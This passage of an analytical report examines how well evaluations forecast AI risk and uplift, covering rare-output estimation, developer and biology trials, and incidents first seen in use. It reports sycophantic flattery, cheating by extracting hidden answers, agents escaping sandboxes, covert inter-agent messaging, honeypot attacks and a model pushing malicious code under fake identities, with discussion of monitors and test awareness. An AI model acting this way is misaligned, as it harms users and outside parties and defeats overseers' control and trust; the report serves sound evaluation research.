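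The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 10,000 samples means only that the risk is probably below 3 in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, but the true value could be millions of times higher without contradicting the ordinary samples.

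The wording of a request also had a large effect. A second model, Grok-3, rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to break the safeguards. The riskiest rewording of that request raised Phi-4's estimated risk to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk of unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

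1 − F(τ)^n

They put 30% of 7,725 reworded requests in an evaluation set and the rest in a deployment set, and the forecasts closely matched the outcomes. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both sets. Keeping all rewordings of a request in the same set would have tested the method on new requests. The formula doesn't assume a straight tail, but it can't forecast a risk higher than any in the evaluation set, because F(τ) is then 1 and the forecast is zero.

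### Rare outputs in very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem in which they could measure very small probabilities directly. They estimated how often small models with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input and found tokens whose true probability of ranking first was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

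The baseline was the constant guess that scored best across all the tokens. It stood in for ordinary sampling, which would usually find no examples within the budget. Two versions of importance sampling did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations came next, and a simple bell-curve method barely beat the baseline. Wu and Hilton developed and finalised the methods on four types of input before testing them on four others, which makes post-hoc fitting less likely. The results on the two sets were similar.

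The scoring was less realistic. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton used a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. A developer would not have those probabilities, since they are what it is trying to estimate. They also found that the ranking of methods can depend on the scoring rule. Their own method often scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but the older activation method could score best when underestimates were penalised more, because it tended to overestimate.

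Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token. The failures that worry people usually take many steps, such as making and carrying out a plan, and Wu and Hilton's experiment does not cover those.

### The missing check against production data

These forecasts are out of sample, because the researchers tested them on prompts or outcomes they had not used to make the forecast. That makes them better evidence than a curve drawn through known results, but they are still not advance forecasts of real use. Jones and colleagues, for example, already had all their prompts when they tested the method, and they describe no preregistration that would show when they decided to fit ten scores.

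The larger gap is that the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study differences between the two, and that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Changes in traffic caused some of the error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and they could cause larger errors here, because one new type of attack can determine the whole tail. The experiments on language models also used single replies, so they don't show whether the methods would work for an agent that uses tools over many steps. The largest deployment sets in the main experiment had fewer than 100,000 prompts, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions.

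No published study appears to have compared extrapolated rates of rare behaviour with production data. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with production rates, but they made their forecasts by counting replayed replies, without extrapolating. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long replies to artificially generated prompts. They warn that their probabilities are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence", since the prompts do not represent what users write.

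A developer could do the missing check by combining the two approaches. Before release, it could draw 1,000 prompts from recent conversations, sample 100 replies to each from the new model, and publish the fitted line. After release, it could measure the elicitation probabilities of 90,000 new prompts in the same way and compare the highest with the forecast. The first step would take 100,000 replies, fewer than OpenAI's simulations used. The second would take nine million, but Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number by stopping early on prompts unlikely to be among the riskiest.

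## Capability scores checked against trials with real users

AI developers also test a model's capabilities, such as writing software or answering questions about viruses. Policymakers and customers use the scores to judge how much the model will help people in practice, including people who want to do harm. This help is usually called *uplift*, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

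A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign who works with AI, or which tasks they do with it, and then compare the results. The naive baseline is "no effect" for a first trial and "the same effect as the last model" for a later one. In the two best-known trials, the researchers also collected forecasts from people who did not yet know the result. Neither trial included a formula for turning a benchmark score (the result of a standard test) into a forecast of uplift, so comparing the forecasts with the results mostly tests the judgement of people who knew how well the models were scoring.

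### Experienced programmers in 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran the first of these trials between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and the tasks took two hours on average.

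The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it could in earlier studies.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the programmers had expected them to take 24% less time. Becker and colleagues described the study's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them based on how accurate their forecasts were.

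| Forecaster | Forecast change in time | Error (percentage points) | Skill against "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers | −24% | 43 | −1.3 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 | −2.0 |
| Economists | −39% | 58 | −2.1 |
| "No effect" | 0% | 19 | 0 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the programmers' forecast would have been off by 26 percentage points. A forecast that repeated the results of earlier experiments would also have been wrong. Becker and colleagues cite two such experiments, in which programmers finished set exercises 56% and 21% faster with AI.

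The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, much as the simulation of GPT-5.4 showed which faults were common but was often wrong about how they would change. The programmers were still wrong after the trial, when they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

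Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The models were also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

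Preliminary work on the same projects suggests one reason benchmark scores could mislead. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic grader that checks only whether the code works would count such work as a success, but the programmer would still have to finish it.

The programmers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. Tasks with AI took 34% longer, or 19% longer after the researchers adjusted for those tasks being slightly harder. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. But the trial covered only 16 people working on code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

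### The follow-up and the programmers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Measured change in time | Confidence interval | Error of "no effect" | Error of "same as last time" |
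|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 18 points | 37 points |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4 points | 23 points |

"No effect" was again the better of the two simple rules, and both intervals include zero. However, METR considers these results very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

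Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the programmer holds back those three because they would be painful without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Assigning the remaining tasks at random can't correct this, because the programmer chose which tasks to submit beforehand.

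Problems also arose after the coin flip. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long the task had taken. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts the data for missing people and tasks and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%. However, the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess.

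Surveying users is cheaper than running a trial. In introducing its survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. The programmers' own estimates after the first trial show that such errors can be large.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes METR's latest trial, a pilot in which every participant worked with AI, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. A forecast of no difference between the models would have been 1×. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back tasks best suited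 to AI. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools in one setting, and no later trial gives a reliable figure for today's models in that setting. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

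### Novices in a biology laboratory

The second trial was about the danger that a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, which developers regularly test for. Test scores gave reason for concern. According to a personal post by one of the trial's organisers (METR, 2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

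Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores carried over to practical work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

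The team registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before anyone knew which results belonged to which group. They lowered the threshold for success at one core task after the study ended, but still before anyone could match results to groups. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded at all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

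For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast these rates: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Active Site proposed the survey in August 2025, when the trial was already running, but the participants made their forecasts before the results were known.

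| | Internet only | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| "No effect" | – | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.8** |

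A forecast of no effect would have been closer to the result than any of these forecasts, whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists were furthest away because they greatly overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI. But they expected AI to add relatively little, so their ratio was the closest to the observed one among the human forecasts. Which group understood AI better depends on the score used. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues treat the differences between them as noisy.

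### How much the biology trial can rule out

The trial had only nine successes in total, so chance could have changed the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times its original level. The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies within that range, so the trial does not refute it.

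Combining Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a 95% range of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference in success rates, which excludes the forecasters' +15 and, narrowly, the superforecasters' +8. The forecast success rate for people with models was also far too high. If 27% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 21 successes instead of four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect, which is reasonable for the number of people who succeed but less certain for the ratio between the two groups.

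The trial had low statistical power because the tasks were harder than its designers had expected. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed, but given the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got at least as far through the procedures on most intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the results.

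A study of computer-based tests found a far larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Applying that factor to the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory would have given a forecast of 22% with models. Nobody made that forecast in advance, and the participants and tasks were different, but the comparison shows that a gain on a test can greatly overstate a gain in practical work.

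In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found from participants' conversations and notebooks that some people with models failed to assemble the DNA because they used the wrong pieces or method. Participants had to choose both before the hands-on work, and could do so entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Another possible explanation for the failures is that a chatbot can't teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used the models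 more did no better at cell culture.

The models often gave the novices wrong advice, even though they had scored well on questions written by experts. A novice may leave out important details when asking for help and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts, so a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but having models correct the advice in old conversations is still a computer test rather than a trial with novices.

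### Trials that finish after the models are obsolete

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they were released, but only in the later sessions. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, whereas developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

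However, trials can be run before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 teams of non-experts, whose tasks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A sample this large would help when successes are rare, but only if the tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do.

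Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for repeats of the biology trial. After learning the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The previous-rate baseline is 5.2% for both years. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five successes and 5.2% is four, so a 2026 repeat of the same size could hardly show whether the forecasters had any skill. A very different result would count against both the forecast and the baseline.

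### Forecasting a test from its description

Forecasters can do much better when the outcome is another test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 benchmark results from research papers, all scored from 0 to 100. They asked models to predict each result from a written description of the task and the test setup, with the benchmark's name and scores removed.

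On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data, GPT-5's forecasts were wrong by 14.6 points on average. The simplest baseline, predicting the average of all the results, was wrong by 23.0. A stronger baseline, which converted each description into a list of numbers and averaged the scores of the most similar descriptions, was wrong by 21.2. GPT-5 had a skill of 0.37 against the simplest baseline and 0.31 against the stronger one. The simplest baseline is slightly generous because a real forecaster would not know the average of results that did not exist yet.

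Seven researchers also tried the task, each forecasting 20 results. On the same cases, the mean error was 19.6 points for the researchers, 21.7 for the average and 13.6 for GPT-5. The researchers' skill relative to the average was therefore only about 0.10.

In retrospective tests of this kind, the model can sometimes get access to the answer. GPT-5 had no search tool in the main comparison. When Park and colleagues let it search the web freely, it could find the source papers for about 70% of the results they checked. They therefore gave it a restricted search tool, which lowered its error slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points. In September 2025 they also ran a live test on 79 results from newly posted papers that search engines had not yet indexed. They discarded any case in which GPT-5 had opened the paper. Its mean error was 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average, which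 is a skill of 0.45. The results already existed, so these forecasts were outcome-blinded.

GPT-5 also gave a confidence level for each forecast. When Park and colleagues kept only the high-confidence forecasts, the mean error fell to 9.9 points. This selection is fair because a user would know the confidence before the outcome. Still, an error of 14 points is large for many purposes. Models could easily score 46 or 74 on a benchmark with a forecast of 60. Such a forecast is useful for planning an experiment but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

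### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

Some test results are hard to establish even after the test. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

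| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR had a standard rule, so it did not have to choose one after seeing the results, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong for someone who needs working software. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

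METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is a kind of naive baseline.

### Why use is harder to predict than a test

A forecaster who predicts a test score knows the grader, the conditions and at least the type of question. The forecaster can also learn from thousands of earlier results, and many benchmark scores are highly correlated across subjects, according to METR's post on the biology trial. Uplift trials are rare, and each has different participants, tasks and tools. The difference in skill between Park and colleagues' forecasts and those for the two trials may therefore come partly from the amount of past data. Even so, Parry and colleagues observe that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters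 expected, whereas forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory.

Use also adds a person and the rest of the job. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of someone's work *k* times as fast, but prompting, waiting and checking add extra time *c*, measured as a share of the original total. The new working time, relative to the old, is

relative time = (1 − s) + s/k + c

If AI doubles the speed of half the work and extra steps add 10% of the original time, the whole job takes 0.85 times as long as before. If the extra steps add 44%, it takes 1.19 times as long, the same slowdown as in METR's first trial, even though AI still doubles the speed of its half. A coding benchmark can give some idea of the speedup (*k*), but the share of work AI speeds up (*s*) and the time added by extra steps (*c*) depend on the project and the person.

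The extra work may also fall on someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the companies chose when to adopt the tools, but it covers far more people, and whole companies instead of single tasks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar limit in science, where researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

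To forecast outcomes in use from scores, researchers would need to measure both for the same models. METR's post on the biology trial proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run on every model. After eighteen months, that would give three pairs of scores and outcomes, the same number OpenAI had for each line it fitted to its Challenging Prompts.

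## Failures first seen in use

Some failures have no test score to compare with the outcome because nobody was testing for them. Four such cases are well documented because the organisations involved published accounts of them. One reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. The other three occurred in 2026 inside AI companies or a government testing institute, often during evaluations that measured something else.

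### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, the group seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release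 process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a measure of approval, even if its advice is bad. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the error to too much weight on short-term feedback. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests did not predict the combined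 effect.

The uneasy testers had noticed something real, but it is hard to credit them with a correct forecast because they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To judge how much such doubts are worth, we would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble.

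OpenAI decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that its evaluations would not catch everything.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Some employees were using it under monitoring when it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case it posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused access to the model.

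OpenAI explains that evaluations intended for shorter tasks may miss such behaviour, because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step, about 2% of 20-step tests will contain at least one, compared with about 86% of 2,000-step tasks. The gap would be wider if repeated failure made the model more likely to take such an action.

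Earlier models were also a poor guide to how later ones would behave. OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop when they met a restriction, but it also says that in the public-posting case they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". If they were looking for vulnerabilities, a test that counted only successful breaches would have missed it, and counting attempts could have given some warning of what a more capable model would do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that a model searching for a way out is a serious failure whether or not it finds one.

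Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The replay was a retrospective check on known failures, and an imperfect one because, as OpenAI notes, the model may not repeat the same action and the reconstructed environment differs from the original.

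OpenAI's one claim that bears directly on forecasting is that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures for this. Mowshowitz praises the pause and the candid account, but sees no explanation of how OpenAI will catch new behaviours it did not anticipate. He warns against using each deployment to "patch the marginal issue over and over" while the underlying tendency remains.

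### The Hugging Face incident

The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environment, communicated with one another without permission and searched other organisations' systems for answers. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

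OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the models' attacks inside the test. The company's published forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and internal coding work, not cybersecurity evaluations, so the incident does not count as a miss for any of them.

People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs, however. In late May a team saw an agent communicating through an improvised message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. A better forecast might not have helped, because the company was slow to act on behaviour it had already observed.

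In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The figures support the part about impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

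But some of the behaviours involved had appeared earlier, during training. OpenAI later found rare cases in its training records of agents communicating through improvised channels. It also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI would have had some grounds for a forecast if it had counted these behaviours at the time, but it found them after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it knew about the incident. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim needs the same caution, because the current monitoring may include those improvements.

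The incident is also weak evidence of how often customers would meet such behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with a product's system prompt and surrounding software. The rate may therefore be much higher inside the laboratory, where a model may run without those safeguards, than in a product, so an evaluation in one setting may greatly misstate the rate in the other.

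An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved between 7 and 13 July (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI chose those dates, which exclude the signs in May and June and the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems.

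OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations throughout a model's development, even for models it will never release, and to use audits to look for failures its existing tests miss. It warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

### A test built around the last failure

After an incident, developers usually turn it into a test for the next model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a honeypot in the infrastructure around the test. The honeypot held a second copy of the kind of answer the model was looking for, and a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails at the real task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

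OpenAI presents this as some evidence of generalisation, meaning that the model applies its training to new situations. It says it built no honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the honeypot tests whether the model also avoids them in an unfamiliar situation that gives it the opportunity. OpenAI also cites results from other tests.

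| What the test counts | When OpenAI built the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | After the incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a planted message board | After the incident | 52% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |

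The last two rows are better evidence of generalisation than the honeypot, because training could not have targeted tests that did not exist yet. They show a large improvement, but Astra still misbehaved in almost a fifth of runs on one of the tests.

The honeypot test covers two planted services during unusually difficult security problems, without the usual cyber safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that a score of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It advises reading the result alongside Astra's remaining failures and its awareness of being evaluated. The number of runs also limits what can be concluded from the zero. There must have been at least 75 runs, since 1.3% were successful. With exactly 75, the 3/n rule would allow a true attack rate of up to 4%, and even that limit would apply only to further runs of the same test.

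Building a test from an old model's failures can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 of 1,000 situations, but never in the same ones. The old model would fail every case in a test built from its 100 failures and the new one would fail none, although the two are equally unreliable. The bias in the honeypot test is probably much weaker, because OpenAI selected the problems for their difficulty rather than for GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on them. But it chose this kind of situation because GPT-5.6 Sol and a similar model had just failed in it. OpenAI also repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out the unwanted behaviour. If it used GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to guide the revisions, the test would make that model look worse than one whose replies were not used.

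On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Both this result and Astra's clean honeypot score could be correct, since a model might leave the test's own infrastructure alone and still be more likely than earlier models to interfere with an outside project. If so, the honeypot score was a poor guide even to another kind of unauthorised attack.

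### Replaying a known failure

UK AISI had a reason to test for supply-chain attacks, because an agent had attempted one during the institute's own testing. In July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity challenge on seven models, which had internet access and ran without their developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

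The institute had intended the internet access for downloading tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In effect, it relied on a previous-rate baseline by assuming that new agents would leave outsiders alone as the old ones had. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction. Its earlier alignment tests on other models used 297 scenarios in which a model worked as a researcher inside an AI company. UK AISI had warned that these covered only a limited range of misbehaviour.

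Unlike most incidents, this one came with a count of all the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. The intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs, but some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The institute also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The figures therefore apply only to this challenge in this set-up, and a customer's chance of seeing similar behaviour could be very different.

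In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reproduce the failure. The team ran simulated copies of the original evaluation, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked again. As in July, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for this. The team found similar behaviour in other companies' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

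Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. A model's answer to a direct question may not match what guides it during a long task, but the results weaken the argument that such attacks are harmless because the model thought the victims were not real.

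Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. If the models behaved better because they were aware of the test, a forecast based on the simulation would be too optimistic about real use.

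The replay shows that a simulation can bring out this failure once people know what to simulate, but not that anyone would have built the right simulation beforehand. The same limit applies to the audit that found calculator hacking in hindsight.

### The missing denominator

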